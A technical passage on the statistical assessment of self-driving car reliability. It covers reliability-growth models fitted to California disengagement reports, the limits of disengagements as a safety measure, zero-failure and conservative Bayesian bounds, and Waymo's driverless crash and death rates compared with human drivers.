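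This baseline changes with calendar time. Merkel instead modeled reliability as improving with miles driven. The two approaches give similar answers if mileage is steady, but they can differ when a company doubles its fleet. The extra miles should speed up the improvement in Merkel's model, but they only produce more disengagements in the calendar model. Which approach is right depends on whether engineers learn mainly from road miles or from work they would have done anyway, and the files don't record this.

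### Forecasts from monthly counts

Merkel's 2018 study used monthly disengagement totals from 2015 to 2017. As a backtest, Merkel fitted growth curves for Waymo and Cruise to the first two-thirds of the monthly points and forecast the remaining third. The Musa-Okumoto forecasts typically missed by about three disengagements, with a standard error of 2.87 for Waymo and 2.77 for Cruise. The forecasts were too low for Waymo and too high for Cruise, so no single correction would have improved both.

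The Gompertz model never converged in that backtest, but it fitted the later Waymo and Cruise data slightly better than the two other standard formulas that Hong, Min and colleagues tried. However, they fitted the formulas to a whole log rather than using part of it to forecast the rest.

One backtest on each of two companies is not much evidence. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) ran a much longer series of backtests on Waymo alone, using 528 disengagements over 51 months. They used eight growth models to repeatedly predict the median distance to the next disengagement from the distances between earlier ones. They scored the predictions with u-plots and prequential likelihood ratios, which Abdel-Ghaly had also applied to System 1.

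Most of the models were biased. As on System 1, Goel-Okumoto was too optimistic and Littlewood-Verrall too pessimistic. Musa-Okumoto had the best calibration. Zhao and colleagues then recalibrated every model against its own past errors, which removed most of the bias and brought the forecasts closer together, although it made Musa-Okumoto slightly more pessimistic. After the 400th disengagement, four of the recalibrated models predicted about equally well, and better than recalibrated Goel-Okumoto. On that basis, Zhao and colleagues estimated the median distance to the next disengagement at about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

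The figure is plausible. If gaps follow an exponential distribution, the average is the median divided by 0.693, or roughly 10,000 to 11,500 miles. Waymo's average in the data of Hong, Min and colleagues is about 12,100 miles. Because the two periods overlap, the similar averages show that the studies are consistent but do not test the forecast.

The distances between disengagements in this log are partly artificial. Zhao and colleagues had only monthly totals, but their software needed the distance from one disengagement to the next. They therefore placed each month's disengagements at random, as a Poisson process would, and repeated the process to check whether the random placement affected the results. This removes any real clustering within a month. If five cars disengaged on the same foggy morning, the reconstructed log would spread those events over the month. The scores therefore measure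 how well the models followed changes from month to month, but can't be used to test whether disengagements within a month were independent.

The forecasts also covered only short periods. Waymo had 224 disengagements in two years, or about one every three days. A fleet changes little in three days, so predicting the gap before the next disengagement is easier than Merkel's task of predicting over many months.

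Zhao and colleagues are themselves cautious about using such forecasts, because a model's past accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate just after the latest software change. The change may have made the cars much worse, and the forecast can't reflect this until the next failure. That delay is short when disengagements happen every few days. Zhao and colleagues consider growth models useful for planning road tests, where errors have minor consequences, but unsuitable for deciding whether a car meets a demanding safety requirement.

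### Three formulas and a spline

Hong, Min and colleagues had exact dates and mileage for every car, so they could fit their models to individual vehicles by maximum likelihood. Besides Musa-Okumoto and Gompertz, they tried the Weibull model, m(t) = θ₁[1 − exp(−θ₂t^θ₃)], which adds a shape parameter, θ₃, to the Goel-Okumoto curve.

They also built a more flexible model, a monotone spline, which does not require the analyst to decide in advance how reliability should change. It represents the cumulative curve as a weighted sum of smooth pieces. Each piece starts at zero and can only rise, and no weight can be negative, so the total never falls. More pieces allow more bends, and Hong, Min and colleagues chose the number of pieces with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is minus twice the log-likelihood plus twice the number of parameters. A lower AIC is better, and by a common rule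 of thumb a difference of less than 2 means little. The table shows how far each model's AIC is above the lowest for the same company.

| Company | Musa-Okumoto | Gompertz | Weibull | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13.6 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Cruise | 5.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Pony AI | 20.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 0 |
| Zoox | 0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

For Waymo, the AICs of the three formulas all lie between 2769.70 and 2770.60, too close to favor any of them. As with System 1, formulas that fit about equally well give different long-run predictions. At constant mileage, the Gompertz and Weibull curves level off, which means Waymo's cars would eventually stop disengaging. The Musa-Okumoto curve has no upper limit, so it predicts that disengagements would continue indefinitely.

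The spline's AIC for Waymo is 2756.21, more than 13 points below that of the best formula, even after the penalty for extra parameters. Waymo's rate apparently changed in ways that no simple curve follows. The spline describes those changes but can't forecast later ones, because its pieces end on day 730, the last day of the data, and the model doesn't define a rate beyond it.

Hong, Min and colleagues use the spline to check the formulas. They give every car a random weight, refit the spline, and repeat this many times to get a 95% band around the curve. A formula is statistically acceptable if it stays inside the band, as all three did for Waymo, Cruise and Zoox.

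This is a lenient test for small fleets. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 cars, the band contained the true curve less often than it should have until the fleet reached about 200 cars. In the smaller fleets, the test also usually accepted a Gompertz curve that was wrong only towards the end, the part that matters most for a forecast. Only Cruise had more than 200 cars. Zoox and Pony AI had 32 and 23, fewer than any fleet in the simulations.

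According to the best-fitting formulas, the disengagement rate fell at Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI but was constant at Zoox, where the Musa-Okumoto parameter for improvement came out as zero.

The Pony AI result depends heavily on two cars. All of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days came from these cars, which drove about 10 miles a day, and so many events in so few miles make the starting rate very high. The band for Pony AI is wide because the curve moves a great deal when the random weights of those two cars change. If few other Pony AI cars were on the road at the time, the data don't show whether the company improved or its first two cars had an unusually hard job.

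### Whether Waymo improved

Pan and colleagues analysed the same 479 disengagements in a simpler way. They added them up by company and month and fitted

expected count in month t = miles in month t × exp(α + βt)

so that β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate. A β of −0.07 means that disengagements per mile fall by about 7% a month. Since monthly totals are enough for this model, any company could repeat the analysis with its own records. The ranges in the last column below are β plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, converted to percentages.

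| Company | β | φ | Corrected standard error | Change in rate per month | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

The quasi-Poisson correction, which multiplies standard errors by √φ, matters most for Waymo. Waymo's φ, the measure of excess scatter in its monthly counts, is 2.03, while 24 months of data from a Poisson process would usually give a value between about 0.5 and 1.7. Without the correction, the standard error of Waymo's slope would be 0.011, and the slope would be almost two standard errors below zero. The correction raises the standard error to 0.016, which is like treating Waymo's 224 disengagements as only about 110 independent ones.

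After the correction, the change in Waymo's rate between the first month and the last could be anything from a fall of about 70% to a rise of about 27%. Pan and colleagues therefore advise continued monitoring instead of a claim of progress. Cruise and Pony AI still show improvement. Zoox's slope is close to zero, but its cars covered so few miles that its rate could have done anything from falling by more than half to tripling over the two years.

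This appears to conflict with Hong, Min and colleagues, whose fitted curve for Waymo declines. Part of the explanation is that they used AIC to ask which curve fits best, and the best of several curves can slope downwards even if a flat line would fit nearly as well. The formulas they chose also favour a decline, because Musa-Okumoto can fall or stay flat but cannot rise, and the other two must eventually fall. Pan and colleagues' evidence for a downward slope is borderline even before the correction.

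The irregular movements that the spline picked up are the rest of the explanation. A spline treats them as real changes in the failure rate. The model of Pan and colleagues allows only a steady trend, so it counts the same movements as scatter, which raises φ and widens the margin of error.

Hong, Min and colleagues also found little sign, at any of the four companies, that some cars were more prone to disengage than others after adjusting for mileage. Waymo's extra variation therefore probably came from something that affected much of the fleet in the same months. Pan and colleagues suggest that the mix of routes or the makeup of the fleet may have changed. A software release could have the same effect.

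The spline better describes what happened to Waymo's cars in 2018, but the wider margin is more appropriate for a forecast, because nobody can tell from these files whether the next irregular movement will be up or down. The correction widens Pony AI's margin but doesn't remove the dependence on two cars, since monthly totals do not show which car an event came from. Cruise has the strongest case for reliability growth, with a steep slope, little excess scatter and the largest fleet.

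### A rate that rises before it falls

A growth model can also fail because the failure rate doesn't follow the shape the model assumes. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025), from a German consultancy, studied Waymo cars in San Francisco that entered service between April 2019 and November 2022. It grouped the disengagements by reported cause and fitted the power law to each group.

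To study disengagements that Waymo attributed to software, Jäger and colleagues used cars that entered service between December 2020 and November 2021. The rate of these disengagements rose at first, peaked, and fell markedly after about six months. A power law cannot fit this pattern because its intensity can only rise, fall or stay constant throughout. The fit was so poor that they ruled out forecasting from it. They name other distributions with the right shape, such as the inverse Weibull, but say that standard reliability software usually lacks them. The S-shaped Gompertz curve could also fit such a rate.

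A better formula would still not explain the rise and fall. Jäger and colleagues had no information about software versions, so they assumed that all the cars ran the same version and received updates together. They measured time from each car's first day in service, whereas an update reaches the fleet on a particular calendar date. Most of the affected cars started within a few weeks of each other, so an update would have reached them after nearly the same time in service.

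All of Waymo's disengagements in the software category occurred between January 2021 and April 2022. Waymo may have fixed the faults, but it may also have changed how it assigned causes on the form.

Perception disengagements, in which a camera, lidar or radar fails to detect objects accurately, showed no such improvement. After about 100 days their rate was nearly constant, with an average of about four years between disengagements. Plotted against mileage, the rate increased, especially beyond 18,000 miles. A combined count would have mixed a cause that was declining with one that was not. Bastani and Chen had a similar situation in mind when they added a constant rate to a falling one, but here the analyst can use the reported causes to separate the two.

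### Disengagements as a stand-in for danger

Analysts use disengagements to assess the cars' safety because they are much more common than crashes and because, as Hong, Min and colleagues point out, it can be hard to say who was responsible for a crash. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses the disengagement rate as a proxy for reliability to work out how much testing a car needs. However, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which reports the same growth-model analysis as Zhao and colleagues, states that the rate "is not a safety indicator".

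The difficulty is that a disengagement depends on the driver as well as on the car. Suppose a car creates h hazards per thousand miles, the driver or the car's own monitoring catches a share c of them, and the driver also takes over f times per thousand miles when there was no real danger. The recorded rate is then

disengagements per thousand miles = h × c + f

For example, a hypothetical car might have h = 0.05 and an alert, cautious driver, for whom c = 0.9 and f = 0.10. The recorded rate is 0.145. After months of uneventful driving, the driver relaxes, and c drops to 0.6 and f to 0.03. The recorded rate falls by almost 60%, to 0.06, and a growth model would fit the decline well. The car has not changed, but the number of hazards that nobody catches has quadrupled, from 0.005 to 0.02 per thousand miles.

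This could well happen in practice. Zhao and colleagues think that better driving software most likely makes safety drivers worse at intervening when they need to, because they come to trust the car and pay less attention to the road. A fall in disengagements can therefore make a real improvement look larger than it is, since part of the fall would come from less watchful drivers and the log records only the total.

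Companies also report their own disengagements, and Zhao and colleagues warn that treating disengagements per mile as a safety measure gives them a reason to improve the figure instead of the car. A company could do this without filing a false report, by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over or by adding easy miles. The incentive alone doesn't show that any company has done so, and none of the five analyses was designed to test for it.

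People do use these figures to judge safety. In an article that calls the technology unproven, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog reported that Nuro went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Disengagements per mile did roughly triple. However, Nuro is working with Uber on a robotaxi service, and a company preparing a new service may also move to harder streets, install new software or ask its drivers to be more careful. Readers can't distinguish these causes from worse driving using an annual average.

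A change of routes alone can have an effect of that size. Suppose a car disengages 0.3 times per thousand miles on city streets and 0.03 times on motorways. If city driving drops from half of the miles to a fifth, the overall rate falls from 0.165 to 0.084 with no change to the car. The files give the location of each disengagement but only the total monthly mileage for each car, so they can't be used to calculate a separate rate for each kind of road, which would correct for this. Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. Zoox, for example, tested in downtown San Francisco, and adjusting for mileage counts its miles there the same as another company's miles on an open road.

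Waymo has tested on public roads in six states, but the reports cover only its miles and disengagements in California. If engineers find a fault in another state and fix it for the whole fleet, the Californian disengagement rate drops with no recorded failure to explain it. A company could also try out risky new software elsewhere and bring it to California once it works. In a growth model fitted to the Californian log, the improvement would appear to come from Californian testing, and the model's forecast would go wrong if the out-of-state programme shrank.

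Disengagement reports omit some hazards. If a car passes too close to a cyclist and neither the driver nor the car's systems react, nothing goes into the log. Pan and colleagues call disengagement a "human-gated surrogate" because it misses hazardous behaviour whenever nobody takes over.

Removing the safety driver also changes what the disengagement rate measures. Jäger and colleagues count 14 disengagements in about 1.24 million driverless Waymo miles up to February 2024, or 0.011 per thousand miles, about a seventh of Waymo's rate with safety drivers from 2017 to 2019. The cars had surely changed in the meantime, but there was also no longer anyone in the driver's seat to take the wheel as a precaution. A remote operator could still start a disengagement.

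### Linking disengagements to crashes

Crashes are the natural way to check whether disengagements measure danger, and companies had to report every collision within ten days. Pan and colleagues advise against counting collisions and disengagements together without an explicit model of severity, since collisions are rarer and worse. A joint model would instead give each its own intensity and estimate how strongly the two are correlated. If months with more disengagements per mile also had more crashes per mile, disengagements would help to forecast crashes.

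Disengagement rates and crash rates could be positively or negatively correlated. Worse software raises both, but more careful safety drivers raise the disengagement rate and lower the crash rate. A joint model that ignored the drivers might find no correlation, even if both effects were strong. To separate the effects, the model would need data on driver behavior, such as drivers' instructions or reaction times, and enough crashes to estimate the correlation.

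### The measures that replace them

In its statement of reasons, the California DMV says it dropped disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department also considered the industry's collective opposition to an earlier proposal to expand the reports. Companies will instead report system failures that prevent the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. If a test driver is aboard, a failure counts only if the driver takes over in response.

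The new definition excludes precautionary take-overs (f in the formula above), which should make the count depend less on how nervous the drivers are. It may also exclude some events that matter. If a car misjudges a gap in traffic while every component works as designed, it has arguably had no malfunction, and a driver who steps in may have nothing to report. Much depends on how companies interpret "malfunction or degradation", and, as with the old reports, they make the first judgement themselves.

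Reporting hard braking requires less judgement than reporting disengagements, because sensors can record it without anyone deciding whether the situation was dangerous. Under the proposal that the California DMV summarised in February 2026, companies would have to report any braking that cuts a test car's speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) at a deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. But the count would include correct responses, such as braking hard for a child, and miss cases where the car should have braked and didn't. The rule would also apply only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, which leaves out slower residential streets.

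The same proposal extends mileage reporting to cars in commercial service, which may be the most useful change for fitting reliability models because mileage measures exposure. It also covers system failures and immobilised vehicles there. A car would then stay in the log when its company moves it from testing to carrying passengers, so analysts could compare a forecast from the test period with what happened afterwards.

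## Driverless crash rates when few crashes have been recorded

California's disengagement records contain hundreds of events, enough to fit a growth curve. Crashes matter more but are much rarer. When a regulator decides whether a company's cars may carry passengers, the company may have had one serious crash or none, which is too few to fit a curve. Analysts usually assume a constant crash rate instead and estimate how high it could be, given the few crashes recorded.

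### The zero-failure bound

If failures occur at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of no failure in t miles is exp(−λt). The 95% upper limit on λ is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

exp(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/t = 2.996/t, or about 3/t

After a million failure-free miles, a company can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about three per million miles. This means that a fleet with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of recording no failures over that distance, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

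*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this bound to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human-driven ones, a company needs 2.996 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years. The required distance is much shorter for injuries and crashes, which are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the same formula gives 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash.

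The bound extends to a fleet that has had k failures. The upper limit is then the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance, which works out as

λ = χ²(0.95; 2k + 2) / 2t

Here χ²(0.95; 2k + 2) is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom. For k = 0 it is 5.99, which gives 3/t again.

| Deaths so far | Upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
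|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/t | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/t | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/t | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75/t | 711 million |

A car as deadly as the average human driver would cause an average of three deaths in 275 million miles. A slightly safer car would probably cause some deaths too, and it would then need a very long record to show that it is safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, a fleet whose true death rate is 20% below the human rate would need about 5 billion miles to show this. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the 100-car fleet.

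Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that a car is safe enough before it goes on sale. That conclusion depends on fleet size as well as statistics. A company that already carries passengers can drive many more miles than 100 test cars, but by then it has exposed the public to whatever risk its cars pose.

### From a clean past to a clean future

Littlewood and Strigini asked a related question in 1993: if a system has never failed, and nothing else is known about it, how long will it probably go on without failing? Suppose that all failure rates seem equally plausible beforehand. After t failure-free miles, the probability density of the rate is t × exp(−λt), and averaging exp(−λs) over that density gives

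P(no failure in the next s miles) = t / (t + s)

When s = t, the probability is one half, so a fleet with 275 million miles and no deaths has only even odds of driving another 275 million without one. Its chance of driving another 2.75 billion without a death is 1 in 11. The exact odds depend on how "nothing else is known" is expressed mathematically, and the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, raises the one half to 71%. Neither choice gives high confidence that the fleet will avoid a death over a distance much longer than it has already driven.

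Butler and Finelli reached a similar limit in the same year for software that controls aircraft, where a typical target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The zero-failure bound then requires 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340 years on a thousand machines. Butler and Finelli rejected designers' hope of avoiding this testing by running several separately written programs side by side and multiplying their small failure probabilities. They objected that the multiplication assumes the programs fail independently, and that confirming this to the necessary precision would take as much testing as the original problem.

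*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* mentions one death per 10 billion miles as a likely target for self-driving cars. Engineers call targets this strict ultra-high reliability. Showing from driving alone that cars meet this target would take 30 billion miles without a death, so showing it with fewer miles requires other evidence.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics can combine the road test with other evidence. The assessor expresses the other evidence as a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, and then updates it with the test results. But few assessors could justify a whole distribution. An engineer might be able to defend "I am 90% sure that this car is a hundred times safer than a human driver", but not the exact shape of the rest of the distribution. When a test has produced almost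 no failures, the answer can depend heavily on that shape.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of a prior belief that they can defend. The result is the worst conclusion that follows from any prior distribution consistent with that part. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to records that include some failures and applied it to Kalra and Paddock's problem.

Let p be the limit the company wants to demonstrate, here 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The assessor is 90% sure that the true rate is at or below p/100, and has no view on how the other 10% of the probability is spread above p/100.

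If the car has had no deaths, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at p/100 and the remaining 10% just above p. The 90% can sit anywhere up to p/100, but a record without deaths supports low rates more than high ones, so this part gains least from the record when all of it is at p/100. The remaining 10% lowers confidence in the claim most when it is above p, where the claim is false. It has more effect just above p than further up, because a car with a much higher rate would probably have killed someone already, so a record without deaths counts more strongly against that rate.

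That leaves two possible cars. One has rate p/100 and a prior probability of 0.9, and the other has a rate just above p and a prior probability of 0.1. After n miles without a death, Bayes' theorem gives

P(rate is below p) = 0.9 × exp(−np/100) / [0.9 × exp(−np/100) + 0.1 × exp(−np)]

Setting this to 0.95 gives 9 × exp(0.99np) = 19, so

n = ln(19/9) / 0.99p, or about 0.75/p

For deaths, this is 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. The safer car has a 99% chance of driving that far without a death, and the more dangerous car has a 47% chance. A record with no deaths therefore roughly halves the odds that the car is the more dangerous one, and raises the assessor's confidence that it is the safer one from 90% to 95%.

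For a general prior confidence θ that the rate is at or below a goal ε, and a required confidence c, the formula is

n = ln[ c/(1 − c) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

The denominator shows that the size of the safety margin has little effect on the required mileage. For an assessor who is 90% sure of the margin, reducing it from a hundred times safer than a human driver to ten times safer raises the requirement only from 69 million miles to 76 million. The confidence θ has a much larger effect.

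### Weaker beliefs and a first death

In the table, the goal stays at p/100 and the assessor's confidence in it varies. The calculation for one death also needs a lower limit on the death rate, because a car with a perfect driving system can still have a tyre burst. Zhao and colleagues set this limit at one death per million billion miles.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
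|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| No prior (chi-squared limit) | 275 million | 435 million |

Zhao and colleagues published the first and third figures for a clean record, 69 million and 476 million miles. With 50% prior confidence, the required mileage is almost the same as with no prior. An assessor with less confidence must require more miles than Kalra and Paddock did, so the method does not always make approval quicker.

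One death multiplies the miles required at 90% confidence by more than twenty. A death is good evidence against an extremely safe car, so the worst-case prior now places the 90% probability at the lowest rate allowed instead of at p/100. At that rate, the chance of a death in 1.56 billion miles would be less than one in half a million, so the assessor's optimism counts against the car.

The result also depends on the lowest possible death rate, which hardly anyone could estimate well. If that rate is one death per trillion miles, the requirement drops from 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million. An assessor who can show that the car's rate is very unlikely to be that low could add that belief and get a less extreme answer.

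In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, conservative Bayesian inference requires 3.88 billion miles of driving with one death to show that the death rate is below 0.412 per 100 million miles. They compare this with 243 million miles by what they call the classical method, but that figure is for a different claim. It comes from Kalra and Paddock's formula for showing that a car with a true rate of 0.412 is safer than a human driver, whose rate is 1.09. Showing that the rate is below 0.412 takes more driving, and the chi-squared limit for that claim, with one death, is 1.15 billion miles. The conservative method therefore requires a little over three times as much driving for the same claim, rather than the sixteen times implied by the 243 million figure.

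The worst prior for one measure may not be the worst for another, and Zhao and colleagues warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that people who reuse it may get results that are too optimistic. Suppose a car has driven 275 million miles without a death, and the assessor wants its expected death rate instead of the confidence that the rate is below p. The two-car prior above gives 0.017 deaths per 100 million miles. Moving the doubtful 10% down to about a third of p, which is still consistent with the stated belief, gives 0.025, nearly 50% more.

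### Whether the prior decides the answer

The 69 million miles arguably prove very little, because a car as deadly as the average human driver would complete them without a death almost half the time. Most of the final 95% confidence comes from what the assessor believed before any driving, and an assessor who started at 95% would have needed no test miles.

Conservative Bayesian inference does depend on its prior, and its defenders do not really dispute this. They reply that other Bayesian analyses also depend on a prior, only less visibly. For example, the uniform prior, which gives nearly the same 275 million miles as the zero-failure bound, treats all rates between zero and one death per mile as equally likely. Anyone who believed that would be 99% sure that the car kills someone more often than once every 100 miles. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the assumptions to a few numbers,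 and a regulator can ask where each of them came from.

Finding a basis for the 90% is harder. Zhao and colleagues suggest pairing the learned driving system with a simpler safety system that does not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can check the simpler system by conventional methods. The company would then base its confidence on what share of similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Nuclear protection systems have some history of this kind, but driverless cars have very little. Zhao and colleagues say no one has yet solved the problem of supporting beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from these cars.

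The method also cannot support a claim that the rate is below the original goal of p/100, however long the clean record, because the stated belief is consistent with a car whose rate is exactly p/100.

Reliability is much easier to demonstrate for less dangerous machines. If a farm vehicle has a target of one failure per 1,000 miles, and an assessor is 90% sure that it achieves one per 10,000, about 830 failure-free miles are enough, compared with about 3,000 with no prior. A company could drive either distance in a few weeks, so it has little reason to argue over the prior.

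### Waymo's first 1.2 million driverless miles in San Francisco

Jäger and colleagues applied the chi-squared formula to Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco. Up to February 2024, the cars drove 1,240,569 miles and had 21 recorded crashes. In most of these, another vehicle hit a Waymo car that had stopped in traffic. After reading the crash reports, Jäger and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be at fault in five.

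Jäger and colleagues compared Waymo's crash record with that of human ride-hail drivers in the same city, whom researchers had followed for 5.6 million miles between 2016 and 2018, mostly on slower streets. These drivers had a crash with a meaningful risk of injury once every 85,027 miles. Since usually only one party causes a crash, Jäger and colleagues doubled this distance to estimate that the drivers caused one such crash every 170,054 miles. At that rate, human drivers would have caused 7.3 such crashes over Waymo's mileage.

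Confidence that Waymo is at least as reliable as human drivers depends on how many of the five crashes could have injured someone. Jäger and colleagues thought two might have. If human drivers average 7.3 such crashes, the chance of two or fewer is 2.4%, so they report 97.6% confidence. If only one crash could have injured someone, the confidence is 99.4%.

These percentages are sensitive both to how the crash reports are read and to the doubling of the human figure. If a different reader had found a third crash with a risk of injury in the same reports, the confidence would drop to 93%, below the usual standard. If ride-hail drivers, who drive for a living, cause only a third of the crashes they are in, the human figure becomes 255,000 miles and the confidence drops to 86%, even with two crashes.

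The comparison for crashes of all kinds is much stronger, and it does not require judging who was at fault. Ride-hail drivers had one crash of any severity every 15,414 miles. At that rate they would have had about 80 crashes over Waymo's mileage, while Waymo recorded 21. It is still uncertain whether Waymo's fleet and the ride-hail fleet recorded minor bumps equally well. Jäger and colleagues note that one of the two human fleets did not record all of its crashes, which would make the human drivers look safer than they were.

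### Which severities 271 million miles can settle

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is more than 200 times the distance in Jäger and colleagues' data and almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for. Waymo had driven 50.7 million of its miles since March, and at that pace a fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

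Waymo publishes its crash rates next to those of human drivers in the same five areas: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash in which its car made contact, whoever was at fault. The table gives the number of crashes implied by its published percentages. The ranges are exact 95% Poisson limits on Waymo's count and assume the human rate is known exactly. Waymo's comparison does not list deaths separately, so the last row uses press reports and the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

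| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 79% to 85% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 77% to 85% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Death | At least 2 | 3 | From 92% fewer to 144% more |

Three serious-injury crashes are enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate because three is far below the human drivers' 58. The precision of a rate depends on how many failures occurred, but showing that it is lower than another rate also depends on how far apart the two are. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it can't obtain the police report in time, but it would have to have left out about 40 for its rate to plausibly match the human rate.

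For injuries, the choice of human drivers to compare with is therefore now a larger source of uncertainty than statistical error. For the comparison, Waymo uses police-reported human crashes and mileage from the areas where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Crashes are also more frequent late at night, but the weights cannot account for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

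Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about three-quarters instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury crashes or airbag deployments, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and some people would prefer to compare Waymo with sober professionals. Waymo replies that no public data give both crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hail drivers, and that comparing with the average shows how its cars change safety on today's roads. Both comparisons are reasonable, and Waymo's serious-injury crash rate would probably be lower in either one, because a group of human drivers would need a rate about 85% below average to reach even the upper end of Waymo's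 range.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That study counted crashes that drivers would have to report to the police, many of them minor. A peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers, covering 56 million driverless miles, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

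Waymo's reduction in injury crashes may not be the same elsewhere. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, 96% fewer than the 404 that human drivers would have had. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 that human drivers would have had. The overall benefit would probably be smaller on roads where rear-end collisions make up a larger share of crashes. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

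### A short backtest

Waymo updates its figures every quarter, so readers can check a simple forecast against a later edition. The edition with data through March 2026 implies 156 injury crashes, 66 airbag crashes and 3 crashes with serious injury or death in 220.6 million miles. If those rates had stayed constant, the next 50.7 million miles would have produced 36, 15 and 0.7 crashes, respectively. The counts in the later edition were higher by 27, 14 and 0.

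All three results are within ordinary Poisson scatter once the injury forecast allows for error in the earlier rate. A constant rate therefore predicted one more quarter quite well, at least if Waymo did not revise its older counts. It was an easy test, since the cars were in the same five areas and the fleet had already driven four times as many miles as it drove in the forecast quarter. The forecast for serious crashes was very unlikely to fail, because at 0.7 per quarter, even a doubling of the rate would usually produce no more than two crashes.

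### Deaths

At least two people had died in crashes with driverless Waymo cars by June 2026. In January 2025, a human driver in a Tesla caused a pile-up in San Francisco that hit an empty Waymo car and killed a 27-year-old man (Infobae, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, 2026). Later that year in Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car, fell into the road and died. In August 2026, a third crash killed a pedestrian in Dallas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of these crashes.

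If every death counts, two in 271.3 million miles give an upper limit of 2.3 per 100 million, about twice the national human rate. The comparison is also rough because the national rate counts each death once, whereas fleet counts would include the same death for every fleet involved in the crash. The national figure also covers motorways and country roads. With the Dallas death included, Waymo would need a total of about 711 million miles, which would take over two more years at its spring 2026 pace, with no further deaths.

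If only deaths that the car caused count, Waymo's total appears to be zero, and the upper limit on its rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles. That almost matches the national rate, but the human figure should then also leave out deaths that someone else caused. If those make up half of the total, as Jäger and colleagues assumed for crashes in general, the human rate falls to about 0.55 per 100 million miles. Waymo would have to drive 550 million miles without causing a death to bring its upper limit down to that rate, and it has driven half that distance.

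The counting rule matters even more under conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor who is 90% sure that the cars cause a hundredth as many deaths as human drivers needs 138 million miles with no counted deaths to show a rate below 0.55, and Waymo has driven nearly twice that distance. If the same assessor counts the two deaths regardless of fault and uses the national rate as the limit, the requirement is about 3 billion miles.

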